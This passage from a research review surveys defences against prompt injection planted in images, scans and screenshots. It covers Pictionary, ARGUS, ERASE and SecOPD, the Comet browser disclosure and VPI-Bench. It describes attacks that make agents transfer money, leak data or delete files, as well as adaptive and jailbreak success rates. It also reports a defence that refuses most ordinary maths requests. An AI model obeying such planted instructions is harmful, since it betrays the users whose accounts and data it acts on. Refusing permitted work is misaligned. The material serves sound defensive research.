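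Their defence compares the two versions and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a change in brightness would explain. It detected all 600 altered files and raised one false alarm on 134 ordinary phone photographs. When the team changed single characters to get past the check, only one of 100 attempts succeeded. The check does much better than the detectors, probably because it doesn't depend on what the words mean. It would not catch a planted sentence that appears in both versions.

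### Labelling text with its source

A transcript normally doesn't record who wrote each line. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) criticises systems that treat OCR output as neutral and handle it as if the user had typed it. Schwarz recommends tagging each piece of text with its source and with what it is allowed to do, and checking both tags before the system acts. The study's experiments used only text, and they document failures but do not test the tags.

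Liu ran a small test of something similar on Sheltron, one of the fifteen detectors, which accepts a label for the source of a text. On AgentDojo, Sheltron flagged 28.6% of harmless tool outputs when Liu labelled them "other", but 10.6% when the label was correct. On a set of customer-service tasks, the correct label reduced false alarms from 85.6% to 4.4%. But with the false-alarm rate held at 1%, the correct label reduced the share of AgentDojo attacks that Sheltron caught from 30.3% to 20.1%. The label made Sheltron less likely to flag any text from that source, which is useful but doesn't help it find attacks.

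For its own forms, an insurer could do better than a single label, because it has the blank version. Software could line up the scan with the blank and give each piece of text a different tag:

| Text | Provenance | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Policy number | Customer's entry in the correct box | Data, once it matches the insurer's records |
| "Attach receipts here" | Printed on the blank form, for customers | Background only |
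| Date note | Printed on the blank form, for data entry | Instruction, because the clerk asked for it |
| Planted sentence | Not on the blank form and not in any box | None; show it to the clerk |

The software would have to enforce the last column itself, because tags passed to the model would just be more text in the prompt, and the model might disregard them. An attacker could also use the box for describing the damage to claim that an inspector had already confirmed it. The tag would correctly mark the sentence as the customer's words, with no authority to approve anything, but the model might still believe it. The method also needs a blank form to compare with, which the insurer doesn't have for a plumber's invoice or a letter from a neighbour.

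## Turning untrusted text into pictures

Pictionary, a method that researchers at ETH Zurich and Leiden University published in September 2026, converts text to a picture. *Render Before Reading* describes the method and tests it. Some defences for scanned forms do the reverse and convert a picture to text so that software can mark or filter the words.

Suppose a customer emails the insurer about the water damage. Normally, software would add the email's text to the model's prompt. With Pictionary, the software draws that text in black on a white background and gives the model the image. The system prompt, the clerk's request and the tool descriptions stay as text. The software usually can't tell which tool outputs an attacker could have written, so it draws all of them. It does not delete or reword anything, and the developer does not have to retrain the model.

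The method works only if a model can read text in an image but is less inclined to obey it than typed text.

### Reading an instruction without following it

Pictionary measured this with 21 pairs of instructions that no single answer could satisfy, such as replying in French and replying in German. Six models received one instruction as typed text and the other as an image, in both orders. When given only one instruction, in either form, the models followed it nearly every time. When given both, they usually followed the typed one. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so about twice as often as it followed the image, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often. Each model answered 420 conflicting queries, so Kimi-K2.6 followed the image only about once, and a few more such answers would have greatly lowered its ratio. Still, all six models favored the typed instruction.

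Neither instruction came from an untrusted source, so this experiment shows only which form the models tend to follow. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, tested commands planted in documents. They gave six models 191 documents, each as text and as page images, and asked a question about each document. The planted commands told the model to add a marker to its answer, change the answer's format, or replace the answer with a fixed phrase.

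On 90 of the documents, the team also asked three models to copy out the planted command and identify what it required. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did both correctly for more than 90% of the marker and format commands in images, but carried out only 38% of the marker commands and 58% of the format commands. GPT-5-nano copied and identified more than half of them but carried out none. These models often read a command without following it, so poor reading cannot explain all the failed attacks.

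But when the user's typed message allowed the model to do what the document asked, Gemini carried out every marker and format command on the same pages. The clerk could therefore still get a model to follow the form's note about dates by giving it permission, but a general permission would also cover a planted sentence on that page.

### Results on ten models

The Pictionary team tested ten models on AgentDojo and on a new test called DirectInject. In DirectInject, the user asks the model to summarize an article, a piece of code, a CV or an email and to answer three questions about it. An instruction planted in the document tells the model to use an unrelated tool, such as one that transfers money. The attack succeeds if the model uses that tool at all, whereas in AgentDojo the model must use it with the attacker's exact details. The team tried seven fixed attacks on each combination of user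 task and attacker goal, and the table shows the percentage of combinations in which at least one worked.

| Model | DirectInject, typed | DirectInject, image | AgentDojo, typed | AgentDojo, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0 | 0.0 | 29.2 | 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4 | 7.1 | 50.8 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 | 55.4 | 83.1 | 41.5 |
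| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 64.3 | 32.3 | 23.8 |

Turning the text into pictures did not raise the attack success rate for any of the ten models. The benefit ranged from blocking every attack on GPT-5.4 mini in DirectInject to modestly reducing the success rate for Grok 4.3 in AgentDojo. On GPT-5.4, 3.6% of attacks succeeded against Pictionary, compared with 12.5% against the DataFilter defence, and Pictionary did not reduce accuracy. The team had not adapted those attacks to either defence.

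Turning the untrusted text into speech also lowered the attack success rate, from 27.3% to 1.3% for one model that accepts audio and from 50.5% to 15.8% for another. The effect therefore seems to come from moving the words out of typed text rather than from anything special about pictures.

The protection also depends on what the planted command asks for. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, drawing the document as an image reduced the share of marker commands that Qwen3-VL-8B followed from 74% to 5%. But when told to replace its answer with the attacker's phrase, the model still did so 78% of the time, compared with 99% for typed text. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed the opposite pattern, still following 47% of the marker commands in images but almost none of the commands to replace the answer. A developer who tested only one kind of command could easily pick the wrong model.

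### Attacks adapted to images

The Pictionary team then let attackers adjust their attacks. One automated search tuned a short addition to an existing attack, and another rewrote whole attacks after seeing how the model responded. Seven human experts also spent 144 hours on the task, at a cost of about $20,000. The team pooled everything that worked and tried it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, counting a combination of task and goal as compromised if any attack succeeded. The results, in per cent:

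| Model | Typed | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3 | 31.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 | 97.8 |

The test had only about 45 combinations, so the improvement for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was one combination each. Pictionary adds little to models that already resist typed attacks, and it barely helped Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

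The 97.6% result for Claude Haiku 4.5 comes from tests in which the system prompt told the model that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. With the default prompt, the attacks in the reported trials never succeeded, often because the model put off vague financial requests.

Attacks developed as typed text often failed when rendered as images. On DirectInject, attacks from one automated search succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 92.9% of the time as typed text and 14.3% of the time as images. When the search used images from the start, its attacks succeeded 56.1% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite but only 1.0% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini. Some models therefore seem to resist instructions in images, while others mainly resist image versions of attacks written for typed text.

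Liu and colleagues saw the same difference when they allowed several attempts from a fixed list of commands. After eight attempts, the advantage of using images with Qwen3-VL-8B had shrunk from 37 percentage points to 3 on marker commands, while GPT-5-nano remained much safer with images.

None of these tests covered false statements, which a model may believe in a picture as readily as in typed text.

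### Exact text and other costs

Turning text into pictures lowers performance only slightly when the model needs just the text's meaning. On τ²-Bench, which tests agents on customer-service conversations, three models' scores fell by 0.9 to 2.1 points. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%, but GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 66% to 56% and 57%, respectively.

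The team used only 100 repair tasks, so chance could account for part of those drops, but the agents' failed edits suggest a real cause. To change a line of code, an agent may have to quote the existing line exactly, and one wrong character makes the edit fail. The share of edits that failed because the quoted text did not match rose from 0.8% to 37.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 3.8% to 14.5% for Kimi-K2.6. Agents could try again after a failed edit, which helps explain why the final scores fell much less.

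Long numbers cause similar trouble. When the models copied out pages from AgentDojo, they got at least 97.2% of the words right, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 92.7% on items such as account numbers, email addresses and web addresses. Many of the errors were missing, repeated or swapped digits. A model could misread the insurer's policy number in the same way. To avoid this, the insurer could have software extract the number from the email, check that it contains only digits, and put it in the prompt as text, since ten digits can't contain an instruction.

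Some models also have difficulty combining facts from different parts of a document shown as an image. Liu and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct answers. On questions that required two passages, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.2 with text but 36.7 with images, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and two other models did not score lower with images.

How the text is drawn also matters. Small type and low resolution made Qwen3-VL-8B follow fewer planted commands, but part of that protection came from making the page hard to read. At the coarsest setting, the model's score on ordinary questions fell from 48.7 to 42.2. Very long documents must be split into pages, because some services reject tall images and others shrink them. In a test with long tool outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 90% of tasks when it received the outputs as text, 14% when it received them as one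 tall image, and 99% when it received them as separate page images.

Pictionary also raised the cost of running an agent by 26% to 55% in the team's tests, because providers charge more for an image than for the short text it replaces. Images can be cheaper for long passages, however. *Text or Pixels?* (Li, Lan and Zhou, 2025) found that drawing long text as an image often saved nearly half the tokens without making the model worse at finding facts or summarising.

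### Pages that are already pictures

*Render Before Reading* states that Pictionary offers no protection for content that is already an image, such as a scanned form or a screenshot. The planted sentence on the claim form is already in an image, which is where Pictionary would have put it. Being in an image also doesn't make text safe, since the tuned attacks on scanned DocVQA pages still succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5.5.

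For scans, the difference between typed text and images matters mainly as a warning that OCR can make a model more likely to follow planted commands. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the same planted marker and format commands in three forms. It followed 71.0% of them in the original text, 1.1% in page images, and 41.8% in OCR transcripts of those images, even though the transcripts contained reading errors.

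An insurer that gives the model only a transcript of each form could therefore make a planted sentence more effective, unless it marks or filters the transcript well enough to offset the added risk. It could also filter the transcript and render the result as a new image, but neither study tested that combination.

Liu and colleagues also looked inside Qwen3-VL-8B to see where it stored a planted command. They prevented the rest of the model from using the vectors at the command's own position. This reduced how often the model followed the marker command from 91% to zero for typed documents, but only from 53% to 47% for images. To reduce the rate for images to zero, they had to block the vectors for the whole page.

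A defence that finds a suspicious sentence on a scan should cover it before the image encoder processes the page. The encoder spreads the command to the vectors for other parts of the page, so hiding only the sentence's own vectors afterwards would leave most of the effect in place.

### How a model tells pictures from text

Pictionary assumes that the model can distinguish words in a picture from typed words. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether 11 open models could keep track of where information came from. Each model received a photograph with a caption describing a different scene, and had to report what was in either the image or the caption. Among answers that clearly came from one of the two, the researchers calculated

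selectivity = share from the requested source − share from the other source.

A score of 1 means the model always used the requested source, and 0 means it had no preference. The best models, including Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, came close to 1, while many smaller ones did much worse.

Some models put special markers, called image boundary tokens, before and after a picture's vectors. These models generally scored higher, but they were also newer than most of the others, so the markers may not be the reason. Hua and colleagues therefore removed the markers, and the word "Caption" before the text, from three of the best models. Selectivity fell but stayed well above zero. They also swapped the markers, labelling the picture as a caption and the caption as an image. The models still used the requested source more often than the other.

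The models can do this because image vectors differ from text vectors. A simple classifier could tell them apart with 99.9% accuracy before the language model had processed them. Without markers, the models still answered questions about the image well but did little better than chance on the caption, which is one piece of text among others in the prompt. In a further test, Qwen2.5-VL-32B relied heavily on the marker when the researchers called the passage a "document" and hardly at all when they called it "text".

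This may explain why Pictionary protects some models better than delimiting does. The clerk's request and a typed email both reach the model as text vectors, separated only by markers that an attacker can imitate. If software renders the email as an image, every word in it reaches the model as part of that image, whatever the attacker writes.

Markers still help, partly because they affect the vectors around them. When Hua and colleagues removed the markers but kept the vectors the model had computed with them present, selectivity for captions recovered from near zero to about 0.6 in two of the three models. With direct access to a model's internal vectors, which someone who can only write on a page lacks, they could also make the model report the wrong source almost every time.

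However, knowing that a sentence came from a picture does not help with a scanned form, where every sentence does.

### Harmful requests in pictures

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) also compared typed text with images, but used 1,000 harmful requests that a model should refuse. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each model gave useful help. The image figures are for the type size that worked best.

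| Model | Typed | Image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9 | 48.2 |

As in Pictionary, images helped some models far more than others. But in these tests a typed message told the model to follow the instructions in the image, so the request had the user's authority. The figures therefore measure how often the model complied with a harmful request, not how often it followed instructions from someone other than the user.

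Other studies of harmful requests found the opposite effect. Derner and Batistič report in *Beyond Words* that drawing requests as images made models refuse less often, especially in languages such as Slovenian and Czech. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, requests encoded in pictures succeeded 41% of the time against a model that refused 89% of the typed versions.

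The Pictionary team's explanation is that refusing harmful requests and following instructions are separate behaviours, and that both are weaker for images. If so, turning untrusted text into images could make a model less likely to follow an ordinary planted instruction, such as one to make a payment, but also less likely to recognise a harmful one. A developer should test both effects before adopting Pictionary.

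Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which images would work as attacks without much computation. They used a separate model to turn each image and its text into vectors, and found that attacks succeeded more often when the two vectors were closer together. Across font sizes, the correlation between distance and success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93. In a Cisco blog post, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues propose using this distance to flag risky images. But the distance probably reflects how legible the text is, and a clearly printed claim form is legible too. The distance could help predict whether a model can read an attack, but it would not separate attacks from ordinary documents.

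### Training that could close the gap

The Pictionary team suggests that models obey typed text more because developers teach them to follow instructions mostly with typed examples. In training, images usually appear as something to describe or answer questions about. To examine this, the team compared four open models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to do what users ask. The table shows attack success rates on DirectInject in per cent:

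| Model | Typed, before | Typed, after | Image, before | Image, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4 | 69.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0 | 57.1 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

In every case, tuning raised obedience to typed attacks more than to image attacks. But InternVL3.5-38B already had a gap of nearly 48 points before tuning, so tuning cannot be the whole cause. The team acknowledges that the two versions of each model may also differ in other ways.

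In a second test, the team trained three open models on 12,379 harmless instructions, rendered as images and paired with good typed answers. None of the examples contained an attack. After this training, planted instructions in images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. The training left the image encoder unchanged, so the increase did not come from the encoder getting better at reading text.

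This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The team did not train the same models on typed versions of the instructions or measure typed attacks afterwards. Any extra training in following instructions might have made the models more likely to follow instructions in general.

Other researchers are already working to close the gap between typed instructions and instructions in images. In *See the Text*, Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted models to read prompts as images because this uses fewer tokens. A small Qwen model averaged 37.3 on five language tests when the questions were typed and 27.3 when they were shown as images. Xing and colleagues also blamed a lack of instructions in image form in the training data. After they trained the model on such instructions, its average on questions shown as images rose to 37.8. They did not test prompt injection, but the Pictionary team's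 experiment suggests that this training would also make instructions planted in images more effective.

Commercial products give developers further reasons to do this. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), which tests image generators on instructions drawn in a picture, Nano Banana Pro followed the drawn instructions better than a detailed typed version, while GPT-Image-1.5 did better with the typed version. People who mark up a photograph to request changes expect the model to follow their marks, and an assistant that operates a computer has to act on what it reads in screenshots. Unless developers also train these models to disregard planted instructions, the tendency that protects Pictionary's users is likely to weaken. A developer who relies on it would have to repeat the attack tests after every model update.

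## Training a model to disregard a planted passage and read the rest

A developer who can change a model's parameters can train it to disregard planted instructions, rather than rely on how it already treats pictures. The difficulty is doing this without teaching it to disregard text in general. LLaVA-1.5-13B, for example, lost most of its ability to read the writing in photographs after ignore-text training.

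Two methods for images, audio and video are meant to block the planted passage and leave the rest usable. ARGUS changes the model's internal vectors while it answers, and ERASE changes the model's parameters beforehand.

### ARGUS: steering the model as it answers

*ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test on which researchers have compared both methods. Each of its 1,000 questions comes with a photograph and a typed passage of background information. Software attaches a plain strip to the edge of the photograph, without covering any of it. The strip contains a planted instruction to output a random string of letters, so a simple text search shows whether the model obeyed. The training examples use different instructions but the same kind of strip.

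The team recorded the model's activations, the vectors it computes at each layer, while it processed either the user's answer or the attacker's. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with nearly 100% accuracy at most layers. Its weights define a direction *v* that points from "following the user" to "following the attacker". To favour the user, ARGUS moves an activation *a* the opposite way:

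a′ = a − αv.

The strength α has to be chosen with care, because too large a push damages the answer. ARGUS therefore works in three stages:

1. A detector at an early layer decides whether the input contains a planted instruction. If it finds none, ARGUS does not steer the model.
2. At one or more middle layers, ARGUS pushes the activations towards the user's side as the model writes. After the first word, it pushes only as far as necessary. Training has already picked a direction that keeps the answers correct.
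3. At a later layer, a classifier checks whether the model is still following the planted instruction. If so, the user receives a refusal.

On Qwen2-VL-7B, the attack reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 30.9%, and the model printed the attacker's string 25.1% of the time. ARGUS raised accuracy under attack to 46.3% and cut the attack success rate to 0.1%. An image editor told to delete the instruction achieved 48.5% and 0.0%, but it took 12.9 seconds per image, compared with 3 milliseconds for ARGUS. On InternVL3.5-8B, the editor also lowered accuracy on images with no planted instruction from 65.5% to 57.2%, while accuracy with ARGUS was 65.3%.

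### ERASE: learning from a blanked copy

Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Erase the Injected Region*, use the image editor's idea only during training. Their method, ERASE, makes the model imitate what it would have said if the planted passage had been blank:

1. Software adds a planted instruction to a picture and records the region it occupies.
2. It makes a second copy in which that region is white. The rest of the picture and its dimensions stay the same.
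3. The student, which is the model in training, reads the attacked picture and writes an answer.
4. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the blanked picture. At each point in the student's answer, it gives a probability for every token that could come next.
5. Training adjusts the student so that its own probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

The loss is the average gap between teacher and student over all positions in the student's answers. If *T* and *S* are their probabilities for the next token, and y₍<t₎ is the answer so far, then

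L = average over t of KL( T(· | blanked picture, y₍<t₎) ‖ S(· | attacked picture, y₍<t₎) ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Both models also receive the user's question.

As an illustration, suppose a user asks for the total on a receipt, which is 840, and a planted line tells the model to answer "approved". To keep the sum short, assume these are the only two possible tokens. The teacher gives "840" a probability of 0.99, but the student gives it only 0.30. The loss at this position is

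0.99 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.30) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.70) ≈ 1.14.

Training therefore pushes the student towards "840". Where the planted line makes no difference to the next token, the two models agree from the start, so the loss is zero and no correction is needed there. Hong and colleagues found that ERASE changed the model mostly at the positions where the planted text had affected it.

The example also shows why the software should blank only the planted region. If it blanked all the text, the teacher would have to guess the total, and the student would learn to guess too, even though the total is visible in its image. With only the planted line blanked, the teacher still reads 840, and the student learns to do the same.

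After training, the model receives pictures as they are. Nobody has to find or blank the planted passage.

### Two recipes from typed text

Hong and colleagues also applied two training methods designed for typed text to the same images.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) puts untrusted text in a message with its own role and trains the model on pairs of answers. The preferred answer is the original model's output when the document contains no planted instruction, and the rejected answer is its output when given only the planted instruction. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

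Training a model to disregard a planted passage can teach it the wrong rule. When the planted instruction always came at the end of the document in training, a Llama model learned to ignore whatever came last, including the user's own request. Placing about half of the planted instructions at the beginning raised its task accuracy on AgentDojo from 15.5% to 84.5%. When asked to rewrite 804 imperative sentences without obeying them, the trained model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8% before training.

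Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecOPD* that a model may answer the user and obey the attacker in the same reply, so a single grade for the whole reply cannot separate the good part from the bad. SecOPD instead grades every token, using a frozen copy of the model that is given the document without the planted instruction. ERASE is similar, but it compares the probabilities of all possible tokens, while SecOPD uses only the token chosen by the model being trained.

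### Results on images

The table gives Hong and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, in per cent. The attack column shows the share of answers that contained the attacker's string. OCRBench is a separate test of reading text in images, with no attacks. They did not report OCRBench scores for the warning or the noise.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Attack success | OCRBench |
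|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 51.7 | 42.6 | 4.6 | 81.9 |
| Warning prompt | 50.2 | 44.2 | 4.3 | – |
| Added noise | 39.1 | 37.1 | 0.0 | – |
| ARGUS | 51.7 | 49.8 | 0.0 | 63.8 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 51.1 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 82.3 |
| SecOPD | 51.6 | 51.7 | 0.0 | 80.1 |
| ERASE | 52.0 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 79.1 |

Noise stopped the attack by making the whole picture harder to see. The last four methods stopped it with little or no loss of accuracy on clean images. ERASE has the highest score under attack, 2.4 points above SecOPD. That lead is weak evidence that ERASE is the better method, because with 1,000 questions each score has a margin of error of about three points. ERASE also scored higher with the attack than without it, which is probably chance.

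On the 7B model, ERASE and SecOPD again had similar accuracy under attack, at 59.7% and 58.4%. Meta-SecAlign did worse there, lowering accuracy on clean images from 59.3% to 51.0%.

The attack was also weak. The undefended 3B model printed the attacker's string in only 4.6% of its answers, yet its accuracy fell by 9.1 points. Much of the damage must have come from the strip distracting the model without making it print the string. To measure this, Hong and colleagues compared each model's predictions with and without the planted text. The average difference was 1.16 with no defence, 0.003 with ERASE and 0.27 with ARGUS, which blocked the attacker's output but did not stop the strip from affecting the model's predictions.

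### What happened to reading

ERASE was designed to protect useful content, but it preserved reading ability slightly less well than the two methods borrowed from typed text. It lowered the OCRBench score by 2.8 points, while SecOPD lowered it by 1.8 and Meta-SecAlign raised it by 0.4. One possible reason is that ERASE's training questions rarely required the model to read the images, because the useful text was in the prompt.

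ARGUS lost 18.1 points, apparently because it refused many ordinary requests. The version trained on images refused 82.9% of the time on a set of typed maths problems. It did so without having steered the model, although Lu and colleagues designed the refusal stage to run only after the detector finds an attack. Hong and colleagues also applied the refusal filter to answers generated in advance, so part of the loss may come from how they re-created the method.

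None of these figures shows whether a model can read useful text and disregard planted text in the same image. OCRBench images contain useful text but no attack, while the attacked photographs contain a planted strip but the user's text is typed into the prompt. In one example, the question is how much the animal in the picture can weigh. The picture shows a giant panda, and the typed passage gives the maximum weight as 180 kg, so a model that ignored every word in the picture could still answer correctly.

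A model could therefore do well by learning to ignore text in a plain strip at the edge of a photograph. Llama's tendency to ignore the last instruction shows that models do pick up such shortcuts. Hong and colleagues partly addressed this with a second test, which used 75 other instructions, such as changing the language of the answer or adding unrelated content. ERASE kept 51.5% accuracy and SecOPD 50.0%, while ARGUS fell to 41.9%, close to the 39.7% with no defence. But this test changed only the wording of the planted text, which was still in a strip in the same position on the same photographs.

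Training with this method requires the location of each planted passage. Developers usually know it because they make their own training attacks. Attacks collected from real use would be harder to train on, because someone would first have to mark each planted passage by hand.

### Attacks that adapt

Nobody adjusted the strips to the defence they faced. Peng and colleagues show how much this can matter for typed text. They trained a separate attacker against each version of Qwen3.6-27B and gave it ten attempts per example. The results, in per cent:

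| Training | Fixed attacks | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 97.9 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9 | 94.0 |
| SecOPD | 1.3 | 9.0 |

Meta-SecAlign looked like a substantial improvement until the attacker adapted. SecOPD held up much better, which suggests that grading each token is worthwhile and gives some reason for optimism about ERASE. But the zeros in the image tests are weak evidence of how either method would fare against an attacker who keeps trying. Chen and colleagues also report that the adaptive image attack from *Repeat-After-Me* succeeds against a Qwen3.6-27B model trained with Meta-SecAlign.

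Developers can include such attackers in training. In *SecPO* (2026), a language model proposes several versions of each planted instruction, a judge picks the one that best misleads the model at that point in training, and the model then trains on it. The process took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for a text model with 8 billion parameters. For images, software could draw each proposed version into the picture before testing it.

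### When text in the picture comes from the user

ERASE assumes the developer knows which passage is unwanted. Another approach trains the model to recognize whose instructions to follow when they conflict. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in 2024 as the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources like the one in the company's Model Spec.

Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, extended the training to pictures. They started with 7,192 typed examples. In each, the system message sets a rule, such as answering in exactly three paragraphs, and the user's request either fits the rule or breaks it. A program checks the answer and rewards the model for following the user if the request fits the rule, and for following the system message if it doesn't. They then made a version of the examples in which the user's request appears as a picture of text.

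The harmful requests used to test the trained models included some split between a picture and a typed message. With a protective prompt, Qwen3-VL-4B complied with 27.0% of these split requests. Training on typed examples cut this to 11.2%, on pictures to 7.4%, and on a mixture of the two to 5.4%. When every training picture contained a request that fitted the rule, the figure was still 22.6%. The model evidently needs to see requests that conflict with the rule, because practice in reading pictures and following the requests in them does not teach it when to refuse.

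This training treats words in a picture as the user's own. That works for a photograph on which the user has written what to change, but not for an invoice from a stranger. Half of the examples reward the model for following instructions in the picture. The Pictionary team found that training models on harmless instructions in images made planted instructions more effective, and this training could have the same effect. Sansoterra and colleagues did not test cases where a stranger's instruction conflicts with the user's request. To cover them, the hierarchy would need a lower rank for image text that the user has not endorsed.

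### Separate vectors for instructions and data

A language model normally gives a word the same starting vector whether it appears in the user's request or in a document. *ASIDE* (2025) instead rotates the vector of every token in the document by 90 degrees, so "approve" in an email has a different vector from "approve" in the request from the first layer onwards. Several text models trained this way separated instructions from data better and resisted more attacks, although their training included no attacks.

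Ordinary models develop some separation on their own, but it may not last through the later layers. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) measured the difference between the vectors for instructions and for user text in Llama 3.1 8B. On its scale, the difference rose from about 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then shrank steadily towards the output.

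Rotating a picture's vectors would probably add less, because they already differ from text vectors, as Hua and colleagues found. Rotating every image vector would also mark a receipt's total and the planted line beneath it in the same way. Software could rotate only the vectors of patches that contain the planted line, but it would have to find those patches first. Liu and colleagues found that the image encoder spreads a planted command to the rest of the page, so much of the command might still be unmarked.

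### A planted line inside a table

A harder test would put the planted instruction among words the model has to read. Suppose a customer sends the insurer a scanned repair estimate with a table of work and prices. A note below the table says to add 20% tax to every price. The clerk asks the model for the total and tells it to follow the tax note. The test could use four versions of the page:

| Version | Correct response |
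|---|---|
| Original estimate | Total with tax |
| Planted instruction in an extra row | Same total, with a warning about the row |
| Genuine repair in an extra row | Higher total |
| Tax note changed to 10% | Total with 10% tax |

A model that skips any row that looks added would pass the second version and fail the third. A model that ignores all instructions in images would fail whenever it had to apply the tax note. The test would also need planted rows in varied places and typefaces, and an attacker who adapts them to the defence. It should include larger models too, since Hong and colleagues tested only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

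ERASE could train on such pages if the planted words had a row to themselves. If they overlapped a price, blanking them would remove the price too, and the teacher could no longer add up the table. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Where the price is still legible under the planted words, the developer could show the teacher the original page. When Hong and colleagues used originals with the strips, accuracy under attack was 52.6%, only 1.5 points lower than with blanked copies.

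Neither kind of teacher would train the student to warn the clerk, because neither is given the planted row. Peng and colleagues note the same drawback in SecOPD, which trains a model to reason as if there were no attack. The insurer would need a separate detector to trigger the warning. The ARGUS detector found every planted strip in its own test, but nobody has tried it on a row in a table.

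## Agents that read screenshots: trained resistance, monitors and confirmation

A clerk who gets a wrong total from a scanned estimate can check it before paying. A computer-use agent may already have paid. This kind of agent is a vision-language model that operates a computer through its screen, using the same buttons and text boxes as a person. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* describes how it works:

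1. A program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot.
2. The model replies with an action, such as clicking at a certain point or typing a word.
3. The program carries out the action and takes a new screenshot.
4. The program sends that screenshot to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

Almost every screenshot contains instructions, and the agent has to follow some of them. Suppose the clerk asks an agent to download a builder's invoice from the builder's website, which tells visitors to accept cookies, enter a customer number and click a button to continue. The clerk mentioned none of these steps, but the agent can't get the invoice without them. If a message on the same page tells the agent to upload the insurer's customer list, the agent should refuse. An agent trained to ignore every instruction on the screen would be safe from that message, but it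 would also get stuck at the cookie notice.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a model should follow instructions in tool outputs when they are clearly intended and low-risk. By that standard, it should follow the cookie notice but not the upload instruction. The hard cases are those in between, where a planted instruction looks like another step of the task.

### A hidden instruction in Comet

In October 2025 the browser maker Brave published an attack on Comet, a rival browser from Perplexity with a built-in AI assistant. Comet's users can take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, describe a page containing an instruction that a person could hardly see. When the user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the language model without separating it from the user's question. The model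 treated the instruction as a command and could use the browser's tools to carry it out.

Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, found the flaw and reported it to Perplexity on 1 October. Brave gave notice the next day that it would publish, and released the details on 21 October. The published timeline lists no reply from Perplexity and no fix. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib demonstrate the flaw but describe no attack on real users. They also explain that Brave is building a competing agent, which gives it a commercial interest.

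Comet's code is not public, so Chaikin and Sahib could only guess that it used OCR. If it did, converting the image to text may have strengthened the attack, since the Qwen model that Liu and colleagues tested followed planted commands far more often in OCR transcripts than in page images. Comet also seems to have discarded the only certain information it had about the text, that the user had not typed it.

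Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but an assistant acts with the user's access, so an attacker's instruction on one site can lead it to the user's bank or email account. Chaikin and Sahib recommend keeping agents separate from ordinary browsing and letting them act only when the user explicitly asks.

Even that second precaution would not have protected users of Fellou, another AI browser in the report. Fellou resisted hidden instructions to some extent but treated a page's visible text as trusted input. Even if a user only asked it to go to a website, it sent the page's contents to its model, where they could override the request. Brave reported this flaw to Fellou in August 2025 and published it along with the Comet flaw. Brave withheld a third flaw, in the Opera Neon browser, at Opera's request and published it later.

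### Planted instructions in plain sight

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on planted instructions that a person would easily notice. It used 306 imitation web pages: 79 each for Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, 46 for email and 23 for Messenger. The planted text appeared in a pop-up, an email or a chat message, depending on the site. In each test the user set an ordinary task, such as summarising the day's news, and left the agent unsupervised. Just over half of the planted instructions called for both leaking private data and doing something without permission, such as deleting a file. The rest called for only one of these.

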